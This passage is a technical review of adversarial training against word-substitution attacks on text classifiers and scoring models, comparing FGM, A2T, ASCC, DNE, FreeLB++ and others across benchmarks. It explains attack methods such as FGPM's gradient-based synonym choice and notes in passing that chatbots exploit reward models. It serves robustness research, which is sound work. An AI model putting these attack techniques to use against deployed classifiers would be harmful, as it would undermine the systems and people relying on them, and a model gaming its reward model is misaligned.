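Training on short embedding shifts can protect against longer ones if it changes how the model behaves beyond the trained region. Let $m$ be the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, and let $G$ be the maximum rate at which $m$ can decrease per unit of shift. No shift shorter than $m/G$ can change the predicted label.

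In the one-word classifier used earlier, the lead is 2.5 and the weights $(3, 4)$ give a rate of 5, so the label can flip at a distance of 0.5. Suppose training with shifts of 0.2 halves the weights and adds a constant 1.25 to the logit. The lead is still 2.5, but the rate is now 2.5, so a word swap can't flip the label unless it moves the embedding by at least 1.0, five times the length of the training shifts.

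This smoothness explanation is consistent with treating FGM as approximately a penalty on the size of the gradient. It works only if the model stays smooth all the way to the synonyms' embeddings, which training inside a small region encourages but can't guarantee.

A second possibility is that $m$ grows because the model learns to keep texts with different labels further apart. Altinisik and colleagues connect this to smoothness. They describe penalising differences between predictions on original and perturbed texts as a way to keep the decision boundary far enough from each training text.

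For attack-based training, one measurement helps separate the two. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT on word swaps generated afresh for every batch. It then measured distances between BERT's representations of 1,000 AG News texts and of versions that had fooled an ordinarily trained BERT. Training reduced the average distance between a text and its altered version from 2.4 to 0.7, while the distance between different texts rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. The model became less sensitive to these swaps without spreading the texts out much.

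However, these distances poorly predict how well the model resists a new attack. On IMDB, the distance between original and altered texts fell just as far, from 3.0 to 0.6, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 25.1% on AG News.

Changes in confidence could also affect the scores. Doubling the weights of the one-word classifier raises its confidence from 92.4% to 99.3%, but it also doubles both $m$ and $G$, so the label still flips at 0.5. Confidence alone therefore doesn't change which swaps fool a model, but it can change whether an attacker finds them, because attacks use the model's probabilities to choose swaps. Lower confidence should, if anything, give the attacker a clearer signal, so it is a weak explanation for robustness unless the model also becomes smoother.

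*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) looks for the cause in the training data. With a large vocabulary and a limited number of texts, some words appear more often with one label by chance. If "definitely" happens to occur mostly in positive reviews, the model learns to treat it as praise, and an attacker can exploit this by swapping the word in or out. Even Naive Bayes, which uses only word counts, has this weakness, so embeddings can't be the only cause. But the paper's attack became less effective after adversarial training in the style of Miyato and colleagues, which the paper takes as a sign that embedding weaknesses had become harder to exploit.

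Four experiments would help to tell these explanations apart:

- Sort swaps by how far they move the embeddings. If coverage is the cause, protection should drop sharply beyond the trained region, while smoothness predicts a gradual decline.
- Train with a gradient penalty and no shifted texts. If smoothness is the cause, this should give about the same robustness as FGM.
- Measure $m$ and $G$ separately before and after training.
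- Divide the logits by a constant and repeat the attack. The labels stay the same, so any change in accuracy under attack comes from what the attacker can see.

Flooding-X is a partial version of the second experiment because it uses no perturbation. But *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* describes it as guiding the model towards a smooth parameter landscape, and a loss that changes little with the parameters may still change a lot with the embeddings. Zhu and Rao could not reproduce Flooding-X's success, but it would not settle the question even if they had.

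### Choosing a real synonym with the gradient

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, keep FGM's linear approximation but apply it only to real synonyms. Their attack, FGPM, estimates how much the loss would rise if a synonym $u$ replaced the word $x_i$:

$$\big(e(u) - e(x_i)\big) \cdot \nabla_{e(x_i)} L$$

FGPM scores every synonym of every word by the dot product of the displacement from the word to the synonym and the gradient for that word. The score is large when the displacement is long and points in the direction of the gradient. FGPM makes the swap with the largest score, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label flips, replacing at most a quarter of the words.

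In the film review used earlier to illustrate A2T, the gradient for "thin" was $(0.25, 0.10)$. Suppose it has three synonyms:

| Synonym | Displacement | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| slim | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.040 |
| slender | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.095 |
| lean | (−0.20, 0.50) | 0.000 |

"Lean" is furthest from "thin", but its displacement is at right angles to the gradient, so FGPM selects "slender". If the best synonym for "wonderful" has a displacement of $(-0.20, 0.10)$, its estimate is 0.080, and FGPM replaces "thin" first. A2T would start with "wonderful", which has the larger gradient, because it does not use direction.

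FGPM needs one backward pass per swap instead of a query for each synonym. On AG News, 200 attacks on an LSTM took 29 seconds, compared with 28,203 for PWWS. FGPM reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 31.0%, nearly matching PWWS, which reduced it to 30.0%. This also indirectly supports the smoothness explanation. The gradient at the original word is evidently informative about the loss as far away as the synonyms, so reducing the gradient should help there too. However, Wang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and LSTMs, not BERT.

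Their training method, ATFL, attacks the current model throughout training and minimises

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 L(\theta, x', y) + \tfrac12 \lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert,$$

where $x'$ is the altered text and $F$ gives the logits. The last term penalises the model for treating the two texts differently. On 200 AG News texts, ATFL raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 37.5% to 88.0%, while its clean accuracy on the full test set fell only from 92.3% to 91.8%. Without the last term, accuracy under PWWS was 77.0%. With the last term but no loss on the altered texts, it was 33.5%, no better than ordinary training, so matching the logits helped only in combination with training on the altered texts.

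### Perturbing between synonyms

ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, allows continuous perturbations but keeps them inside the convex hull of each word's synonyms. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are a word and its synonyms, the perturbed embedding is a weighted average:

$$\hat e(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\, e(u_j), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij} = 1.$$

The attack adjusts the weights on the candidate words, not the embedding, so it can't leave the hull. Every permitted swap is a corner of the hull, with all the weight on one word. For a linear model, the worst point would always be a corner, so training on the hull would amount to training on real swaps, but for a neural network the worst point can lie between words.

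ASCC discourages such in-between points with a penalty on entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. For a text of $n$ words, the attack maximises

$$4\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid e(x))\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat e(x))\big] - \frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i),$$

where $H(w_i)$ is the entropy of the weights for word $i$. Put "thin" at the origin, with "slim" and "slender" at the displacements in the table. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give the point $(0.21, 0.07)$, which is close to none of the three words, and an entropy of 1.03. Weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95 give $(0.29, 0.19)$, almost exactly "slender", and an entropy of 0.23. Removing the penalty reduced a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS on IMDB from 75.7% to 61.6%.

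Dong and colleagues also trained models with a ball around each word, an adaptation of Miyato and colleagues' method, and report the best result for radii from 0.1 to 1. These are accuracies under PWWS:

| Training | LSTM, IMDB | Convolutional network, IMDB | Bag of words, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Ball around each word | 11.7% | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| ASCC | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.1% |

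This is the most direct evidence that the shape of the region matters. The ball has a separate budget for each word, which allows more change than FGM's single budget for the whole text, but a ball of radius 1 in normalised embeddings probably contains few synonyms or none. Its gains on IMDB are therefore hard to attribute to covering synonyms, and ASCC's gains are much larger. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy from 16.4% to 70.2% under a genetic attack, which repeatedly recombines the most damaging variants. But clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, a much larger drop than with FAT or FreeLB++.

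DNE, from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, uses the same weighted average but draws the starting weights at random:

$$(w_{i1}, \dots, w_{ik}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k)$$

Small values of $\alpha$ put nearly all the weight on one word, which imitates a swap. Very large, equal values spread the weight evenly, giving the point $(0.17, 0.03)$ for "thin", "slim" and "slender". DNE then moves the weights along the loss gradient in several small steps and trains on every point along the way.

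DNE also samples when it classifies, drawing 16 perturbed versions of the text it receives and combining the predictions. If an attacker has already replaced "thin" with "slender", these samples come from the hull around "slender", which may include words not on the list for "thin". Zhou and colleagues therefore widen the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms. Without the wider hull, accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack fell by 45 points, from 75.4% to 30.4%. Leaving out the gradient steps lowered it by 34.6 points.

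On IMDB, DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 0% to 77.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.2%. Replacing words with random synonyms and combining the predictions in the same way reached only 8.1%. With BERT on SNLI, DNE reached 61.6%, not far above the 58.2% from training on altered texts.

Part of the benefit of both methods comes from changes to the embeddings. Each perturbed point is a mixture of several words' embeddings, so a training update moves all of them together. When Zhou and colleagues updated only the original word's embedding, accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 12.8 points. Dong and colleagues took the word vectors from an ASCC-trained LSTM, froze them and trained a new LSTM on them normally. The new LSTM kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one with ordinary GloVe vectors.

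Yang, Wang and He's FTML goes further by reducing $d$ directly, and it runs no attack during training. It adds a loss term that pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen words. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 16.6% to 81.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. ASCC reached 65.1% in the same test, with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An epoch took 12 minutes with FTML, 100 with ASCC and 11 with ordinary training.

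### The need for a synonym list

All of these methods require the defender to choose a synonym set before training. In the tests of ASCC, DNE and FTML, the defender had a great advantage because the attacker used the same kind of list, with about eight neighbours per word in counter-fitted embeddings. TextFooler uses up to 50 candidates per word. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from the sentence around the word, so no fixed list can contain them all. Yang, Liu and He make this their main argument for embedding perturbation, which needs no list, and note that robustness declines when the attacker's synonyms differ from the defender's.

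A longer synonym list has drawbacks. In DNE, giving more weight to synonyms of synonyms raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 68.2% to 76.4% in one setting, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. Longer lists are also likely to contain more mistakes, and even short ones contain some. FGPM changed "a high school student" to "a high school schoolchildren" when attacking one model, and replaced "doing" with "fact" in the same text when attacking another.

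BERT splits some words into pieces, which leaves the defender no single embedding to pull towards a synonym. So Yang, Wang and He added whole words to BERT's vocabulary, expanding it from 30,522 entries to 59,734. When they included only the 30,000 most frequent words in the dataset instead of 50,000, FTML's accuracy under the PWWS attack fell from 81.2% to 64.7%.

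## Embedding perturbation and attack-based training under the same attacks

No easily found study tests both FGM and A2T against the same attacks. Scores from separate papers can't be compared reliably, because even an undefended BERT gets very different scores from paper to paper under the same nominal attack limits. A few studies make similar comparisons, either between A2T and FreeLB++, the stronger relative of FGM, or between a one-step perturbation much like FGM and another form of attack-based training.

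### A2T and FreeLB++

The closest comparison is in *SemRoDe*, where Formento, Feng and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on AG News, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. They attacked 500 test texts per model with PWWS, BERT-Attack, TextFooler and TextBugger. Each attack followed the limits in Li and colleagues' benchmark and could change at most 30% of the words on all three datasets.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. The last column gives results for a simpler form of attack-based training, which runs TextFooler once to produce altered texts equal in number to a tenth of the training set. It weights the loss on the altered texts and the loss on the originals equally.

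| Model and dataset | Ordinary | A2T | FreeLB++ | TextFooler, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 30.4% | 41.6% | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 11.4% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 13.8% | 13.8% | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 32.2% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 14.2% | 14.0% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 12.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

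Across all four attacks, FreeLB++ beat A2T in 19 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and lost in four. Its lead was clearest on AG News, where BERT's average accuracy under attack was 58% with FreeLB++, 47% with A2T and 43% with ordinary training. On the short film reviews of SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, neither method helped BERT much, and most of the differences between the two methods were within the sampling error of three or four points. With RoBERTa, FreeLB++ gained four to five points on those two datasets, while A2T did slightly worse than ordinary training.

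A2T's overall record is weak, as it raised accuracy under attack in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in nine. With BERT, however, A2T lost no clean accuracy, while FreeLB++ lost between 0.8 and 3.2 points.

The results are also an independent check on FreeLB++. Its 52.8% on AG News is close to the 51.5% that Li and colleagues reported. But ordinary BERT scored higher this time, so the gain was 22 points instead of 32.

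Attack-based training can do as well as embedding perturbation. Training on TextFooler's output beat A2T in 22 of the 24 combinations and FreeLB++ in 14. Some of those wins came under TextFooler itself, where the defence had the obvious advantage of having trained on the same attack. But on AG News, at least with BERT, it was also about level with FreeLB++ under the other three attacks. A likely reason A2T did poorly is that its attack is mild, with much stricter filters than TextFooler's.

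How the model uses the altered texts also matters. Formento and colleagues' method penalizes the distance between the distributions of the model's internal representations for the original and altered texts. With altered texts from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under that attack reached 69.4% on AG News, 40.2% on SST-2 and 39.0% on Rotten Tomatoes. The last two figures are more than double those in the table. This method also froze the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers, which the other methods did not, and that could account for part of the gain.

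Formento and colleagues regenerated the altered texts every epoch, as A2T does, but this did not significantly improve their method's results on Rotten Tomatoes. That fits Ivgi and Berant's experiments, where repeating the attack helped greatly on long IMDB reviews but hardly at all on SST-2. None of the three datasets compared here contains long texts, on which A2T did best in Yoo and Qi's own tests.

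On Rotten Tomatoes, generating altered texts and training with A2T took about nine times as long as ordinary training. FreeLB++, with 30 gradient steps per update, took about 13 times as long, and the single round of TextFooler took about three times as long. A2T took longer than TextFooler, even though its attack takes little computation, partly because it aimed for about twice as many altered texts. Its attack also fails on most Rotten Tomatoes reviews, so it has to try many more of them to get enough successes.

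One method in the study, DSRM ("distribution shift risk minimization"), takes a single gradient step per update. With BERT, it beat FreeLB++ under TextFooler on both short-text datasets but scored only 37.4% on AG News. Formento and colleagues group it with the embedding methods, but it perturbs the distribution of the training data, so its scores are weak evidence about FGM. They also trained it for up to 50 epochs and kept the best model, an advantage that A2T did not have.

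### A one-step perturbation and attack-based augmentation

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) has the best comparison for a method close to FGM. It compares shifting the embeddings by one gradient step of limited Euclidean length with FreeLB++ and AMDA. AMDA is a form of attack-based training that adds altered texts to the training set, along with new examples made by interpolating between existing ones.

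They trained RoBERTa with three random seeds and attacked 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. These are the average accuracies under TextFooler:

| Training | SST-2 | AG News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| One-step perturbation | 44.0% | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 43.4% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| AMDA | 41.8% | 44.3% | 32.0% |

The one-step perturbation beat AMDA on all three datasets under TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and a misspelling attack. Some margins are tiny, such as 74.3% against 74.2% for SST-2 under BERT-Attack, but the seven-point lead on BoolQ is far larger than the variation between seeds. Clean accuracy on BoolQ fell by 1.7 points with the one-step perturbation and by 1.4 with AMDA, and it hardly changed on the other two datasets.

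Training with one gradient step also did as well as FreeLB++ in these tests. This agrees with the finding behind FAT, that one gradient step and several produce similar shifts, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 benchmark, where FreeLB++ did much better than other embedding methods. The gain from FreeLB++ also varies between tests. On AG News, it was only four points over ordinary training here, compared with 14 for RoBERTa in the tests by Formento and colleagues.

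Raman and colleagues found a larger effect from changing how the model classifies. They appended a phrase such as "This movie is" and a masked word to the input, then fine-tuned the model to fill the gap with a word standing for the label. Ordinary fine-tuning instead adds randomly initialised layers on top of the pretrained model. Without adversarial training, the masked-word method reached 46.9% on SST-2, 51.5% on AG News and 42.9% on BoolQ, better than every method in the table. Adding the one-step perturbation raised these scores to 53.8%, 62.7% and 52.2%. The gain on AG News was 11 points, compared with five when the perturbation was used with the usual classification layers.

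Two more studies compare the families, using other attacks to generate the training texts. One uses HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which swap will raise the loss most. On one dataset in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), BERT trained on HotFlip's output kept 35.3% accuracy under TextFooler, and BERT trained with FreeLB kept 40.1%, when the attacker had 12 candidate substitutes per word. With 50 candidates, these scores fell to 18.2% and 20.1%, so the number of candidates mattered far more than the choice of defence. On SST-2, *TextGrad* (2022) compares PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and training on TextFooler's output with training on its own gradient-driven text attack, and concludes that only the last defended against a wide range of attacks.

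Altinisik and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Raman and colleagues. They tested BERT on Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, and found that training on altered or augmented texts improved robustness more than perturbing embeddings did. They perturbed embeddings with basic, PGD-style methods, and describe the results as a lower bound on what improved versions would achieve. FreeLB++ could therefore do better, but it is less clear that FGM could, because it is even simpler than the methods they tested. Raman and colleagues' one-step result remains the best evidence that FGM can compete with attack-based augmentation, but it covers only one model family and one form of augmentation.

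### The 2021 benchmark

The benchmark by Li and colleagues tests close substitutes for FGM and A2T, but not the methods themselves, on both short and long texts. Adversarial data augmentation, which adds attack-generated texts to the training set, replaces A2T. PGD and FreeLB are the closest methods to FGM.

Li and colleagues limited the attacks because many published ones can change every word in a text if necessary, which they considered too hard for any defence to resist. They relaxed the limits step by step until doing so no longer made much difference to the attacks' success, and this led to the caps on substitutes and changed words described earlier. They also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 and set the query budget at 50 times the length of the text, or about 2,200 queries for an average AG News item and 10,400 for an average IMDB review.

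The scores are accuracies for BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

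Under TextFooler, augmentation beats FreeLB by seven points on AG News but loses to it by ten on IMDB. AG News items average 44 words and IMDB reviews average 208, so a fixed number of altered reviews covers a much smaller share of the possible attacks. Embedding perturbation avoids this problem because it computes a new shift for every text at every update.

A2T would probably do better on IMDB than augmentation did, since it repeatedly attacks the current model. Yoo and Qi's results imply a gain of about 18 points under TextFooler on IMDB, twice the gain from augmentation in this benchmark, though their attacks had different limits. Augmentation also had an advantage over the embedding methods because, as Li and colleagues point out, the defender has to know which attack to use when generating the training texts.

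The ranking of methods on AG News also depends on the perturbation budget. With the enlarged budget described earlier, PGD reached 45.2% under TextFooler, ahead of augmentation. Nobody tuned augmentation similarly, for example by renewing the altered texts or adding more. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own method. They chose its number of steps separately for each dataset but kept the other methods' settings from their original papers, so some of FreeLB++'s lead may come from this tuning.

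Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, below both FreeLB and augmentation. The differences are within the sampling error, so FreeLB++ may not be worse than FreeLB. But its 30 gradient steps gave no extra protection against BERT-Attack, which takes substitutes from the context, even though they added 20 points under TextFooler. On IMDB, FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 18 points under BERT-Attack, so the AG News result can't be explained simply by large perturbations failing against substitutes from a language model.

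None of these methods lowered clean accuracy much. Augmentation reduced it by 0.1 points on AG News and 0.2 on IMDB, while the three embedding methods raised it by between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

To remove the advantage that ASCC and DNE had in their own tests, Li and colleagues gave the attacker synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and the defender synonyms from ordinary GloVe embeddings. They then repeated the AG News test with a shared list, for ASCC, DNE and SAFER. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms and combines the model's predictions on the resulting versions. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

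| Defence | Separate lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |

Methods that use a substitution list scored 11 to 16 points higher when they shared the attack's list than when they used a separate one. Ordinary BERT scored 19.1%, so sharing the list accounts for more than half of each method's total gain over BERT. With separate lists, ASCC and DNE both scored lower than FreeLB, which uses no list.

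The attacker and defender used separate synonym lists, but for words on both lists, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Formento and colleagues, however, found that counter-fitted and GloVe substitutes overlap by only 10.4% on average. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. If a defender has eight synonyms for a word and an attacker has 50, six shared words make up 75% of the defender's list but only 12% of the two lists combined, and the defender still misses 44 of the attacker's options. Counter-fitted substitutes overlap even less with BERT's predictions (3.6%) and WordNet (1.6%).

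A2T takes its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler also uses. Testing with TextFooler therefore gives A2T some of the advantage that ASCC and DNE had with a shared list. A2T's scores in *SemRoDe* partly fit this. On AG News with BERT, A2T gained 11 points under TextFooler but only two each under PWWS and TextBugger, and it lost slightly under BERT-Attack. With RoBERTa, it gained 15 points under TextFooler and 11 under PWWS, so the protection sometimes carries over to WordNet synonyms.

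The source of the synonyms can't explain all the differences between attacks. With BERT as the classifier, FreeLB++ also gained more under TextFooler (22 points) than under BERT-Attack (nine), although it uses no synonym list. A2T may also depend less on a shared source than ASCC does, because its strict filters already exclude many of TextFooler's candidates. Still, A2T's accuracy under TextFooler probably overstates its accuracy against an attacker with a different source. To measure the effect of the source, researchers could train two versions of A2T with the same filters, one using counter-fitted substitutes and the other using WordNet, and run PWWS and TextFooler against both.

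### Small gains in the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin's results for embedding perturbation were much less encouraging. On SST-2 with BERT, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 8.73%, and FreeLB raised it to 8.57%. Training-time temperature scaling, which rescales the model's confidence without any perturbation, raised it to 41.63%. In their timings with RoBERTa, PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training, FreeLB 2.6 times and temperature scaling 1.1 times.

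The results differ from those of 2021 partly because the later benchmark leaves out FreeLB++, which scored best in the earlier one. PGD with its usual settings gained only six points on AG News in 2021. Even so, FreeLB gained 12 points on AG News and 19 on IMDB that year, compared with two in the later benchmark.

The attacks in the new test were stronger because Wang and Lin used TextAttack's default settings. The TextFooler defaults listed by Morris and colleagues set much the same limits on candidates and sentence similarity as the 2021 benchmark, but they let the attack replace any number of words and make unlimited queries. A defence that forces an attacker to change four words of a ten-word sentence instead of two would pass a test that caps replacements at 30% of words, but fail one without the cap.

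Stronger attacks aren't the whole explanation, as a later study with the same default settings shows. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, tested BERT on six datasets, with these accuracies under TextFooler:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective sentence | 25.3% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| SICK | Whether one sentence follows from another | 20.8% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
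| CR | Sentiment of customer reviews | 4.0% | 14.6% | 11.7% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 2.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 6.3% | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of film reviews | 5.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% |

The gain from embedding perturbation depends heavily on the data. PGD gained 22 points on SUBJ without any cap on the attack, but only six on each set of film reviews. Formento and colleagues weakened the attack by capping it and used a larger perturbation, with 30 steps of FreeLB++, but BERT still gained only five points on SST-2, compared with 22 on AG News.

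Length can't be the reason, since SUBJ also consists of single sentences. A more plausible explanation is how the evidence for a label is spread across the text. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two adjectives, so an attacker may need to find damaging substitutes for little else. The topic of a news item, or the subjective tone of a sentence, usually shows in many words. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could easily do so by measuring how many words one has to delete from a text before an ordinary classifier's prediction changes.

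Variation between experiments also contributes to the differences in results. The two 2025 papers share a first author, an attack library and a set of default attacks, but PGD gained 2.1 points on SST-2 in one and 6.3 in the other. A four-point difference between papers is therefore not enough to rank one defence above another.

The results also depend on the model. Across Wang and Lin's four classification datasets, PGD raised BERT's average accuracy under TextFooler by six points, left RoBERTa's unchanged and lowered DeBERTa's by about two points. The 2021 benchmark used only BERT, which may have made embedding perturbation look more generally useful than it is. But RoBERTa did benefit in the tests by Raman and colleagues and by Formento and colleagues, so the method can work on that model under other settings.

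Wang and Lin blame the method, arguing that perturbed embeddings may not represent the texts that attackers write. This is a reasonable concern, but their benchmark can't confirm it because it includes no method that trains on substituted words. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested such a method on SST-2, adding one to four altered versions of each training text. Robustness generally improved as they added more versions, then levelled off at around three or four. It never matched the robustness of their own method, which removes the dominant direction from the model's representations of each text. Even the best of these defences left BERT with 30% accuracy under TextFooler.

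### Transfer between attacks and combined training

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compare the two kinds of training on models that score texts instead of labeling them. Retrievers find passages relevant to a search query, rerankers improve the order of those passages, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one.

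The embedding method is very close to FGM. It starts from a small random shift, takes one gradient step within a limited distance, and trains on the sum of the original and perturbed losses. The attack-based method makes one round of HotFlip swaps in each text and penalises the model if the altered text scores higher than the original. A third method trains on simple edits such as misspellings and duplicated words, and a fourth trains on texts with unrelated content inserted. The combined method uses all four.

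The attacks were much less restricted than those in the classifier benchmarks. They could make up to 512 successive edits, comparing 256 candidates at each step, and were not limited to a synonym list. Almost all of them succeeded, so the number of edits is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average number, counting failed attacks as 512. In the language-model swaps, a masked language model generates the candidate replacements, much as in BERT-Attack. Neither the one-step perturbation nor HotFlip training uses such swaps.

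| Model and attack | Ordinary | One-step perturbation | HotFlip training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, HotFlip swaps | 16 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Retriever, language-model swaps | 34 | 36 | 35 | 44 |
| Reranker, HotFlip swaps | 62 | 76 | 178 | 151 |
| Reranker, language-model swaps | 88 | 91 | 111 | 116 |
| Reward model, HotFlip swaps | 94 | 123 | 258 | 272 |
| Reward model, language-model swaps | 49 | 66 | 76 | 83 |

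HotFlip training worked best against HotFlip. It nearly tripled the number of edits needed to attack the reranker and reward model, while the one-step perturbation raised it by less than a third. Under the language-model swaps, which were new to both methods, HotFlip training still did better on those two models, but by a smaller margin. On the retriever, the two methods were about equal, and neither helped much. Against simple edits such as misspellings, the one-step perturbation did better on the retriever, and HotFlip training did better on the other two models.

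Attack-based training thus transferred somewhat better overall, but much of its benefit was specific to the attack used in training. Its lead also depends on the kind of model. Tamber and colleagues used a BERT-based retriever, a reranker built on Qwen3 and a reward model built on Llama 3.2. Only the retriever resembles the classifiers in the other studies, and the methods tied on it.

The one-step perturbation performed better than HotFlip training in ordinary use. It raised the retriever's average score on standard benchmarks from 57.0 to 58.1 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2, while HotFlip training lowered the retriever's score to 56.8 and left the reranker's unchanged. The reward model's score barely changed with either method. This matches the pattern from FGM's original use as a regulariser.

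Neither method protected reliably against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the ordinary reranker's score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 20.1% after one-step training and 21.8% after HotFlip training, but 0.2% after training on insertions. Tamber and colleagues conclude that a defence against swaps can't be relied on to stop insertions, and vice versa.

The combined method was usually the most robust, and it roughly matched insertion training against inserted sentences. But the reranker trained only on HotFlip swaps did better under the HotFlip attack, needing 178 edits compared with 151 for the combined one. We can't tell from these results how much comes from pairing embedding perturbation with word swaps, because the combination also includes misspellings and insertions. Training on simple edits alone raised the reward model's average under HotFlip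 swaps from 94 to 176. An experiment with only the one-step perturbation and HotFlip would isolate the effect of the pairing. The equivalent for classifiers would be FGM with A2T.

The extra robustness had a practical benefit for reward models. A chatbot trained with a reward model tends to find answers that score well without being good, much as an attacker would. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with an ordinary reward model and with one from the combined method. In one of the two settings they tried, another language model preferred the answers from the version trained with the combined method's reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and those from the ordinary version in 39.9%.

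Tamber and colleagues also describe MixAT, a 2025 method that combines paraphrased attacks with PGD-style embedding perturbation when training generative models. The two parts gave complementary gains in robustness, but the models often got worse at ordinary tasks.

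## How much of the measured robustness is real

Accuracy under attack rises when a classifier becomes harder to fool, but also when the attack has tighter limits or searches badly. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these caused the rise.

### Attack settings

The film review used earlier to illustrate A2T shows how much depends on an attack's limits. The attack replaced "wonderful" with "terrific", then "thin" with "slender", and the label flipped at the fifth substitute it tried. Four changes to the settings could make the same classifier look more robust:

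- With a cap of one changed word, the attack would stop at "terrific", with the positive label still at 71%.
- With a query budget that allowed only four substitutes, it would stop at "slim", with the label at 58%.
- With one candidate per word, it would try "marvellous" and "slim" but not the more damaging substitutes.
- With a stricter similarity threshold, it might have to reject "slender".

The query budget and the length of the candidate list also interact. The 2021 benchmark allows 50 queries per word of text, which rarely stops the attack because TextFooler needs about that many to try all 50 candidates for every word. With a fixed budget of 2,000 queries, TextFooler could rank the words of a 208-word review and then try full candidate lists for only about 35 of them. When the budget is small, a longer candidate list can weaken an attack because each word uses more queries.

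Papers that state the same settings can still get very different results. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, and Wang and Lin both attacked BERT classifiers on Rotten Tomatoes with TextAttack's default version of TextFooler. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 85.1% and 85.6%. Accuracy under attack was 21.0% in the first study and 3.9% in the second, which means attack success rates of 75% and 95%. The BERT in the first study had no defence, yet its rate was lower by a margin that would look like a clear improvement if a defence had produced it. Training details or software versions may explain the gap. Gaps can be even larger when the stated settings differ, such as the 47-point gap between two studies of A2T's own attack on IMDB.

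Some tables mix results from different attack settings. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for its own defence, GBM, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++ and 10.3% for undefended BERT. The two lower figures, and the 26.0% listed for PGD, match the 2021 benchmark to the decimal. That benchmark capped the number of changed words, whereas Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's original default settings on a sample of 500 reviews. The defaults should make the attack stronger, so the mismatch doesn't explain GBM's high score. But without an undefended model attacked in the same run, readers can't tell how much of the 90.6% comes from the defence.

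### Extreme confidence

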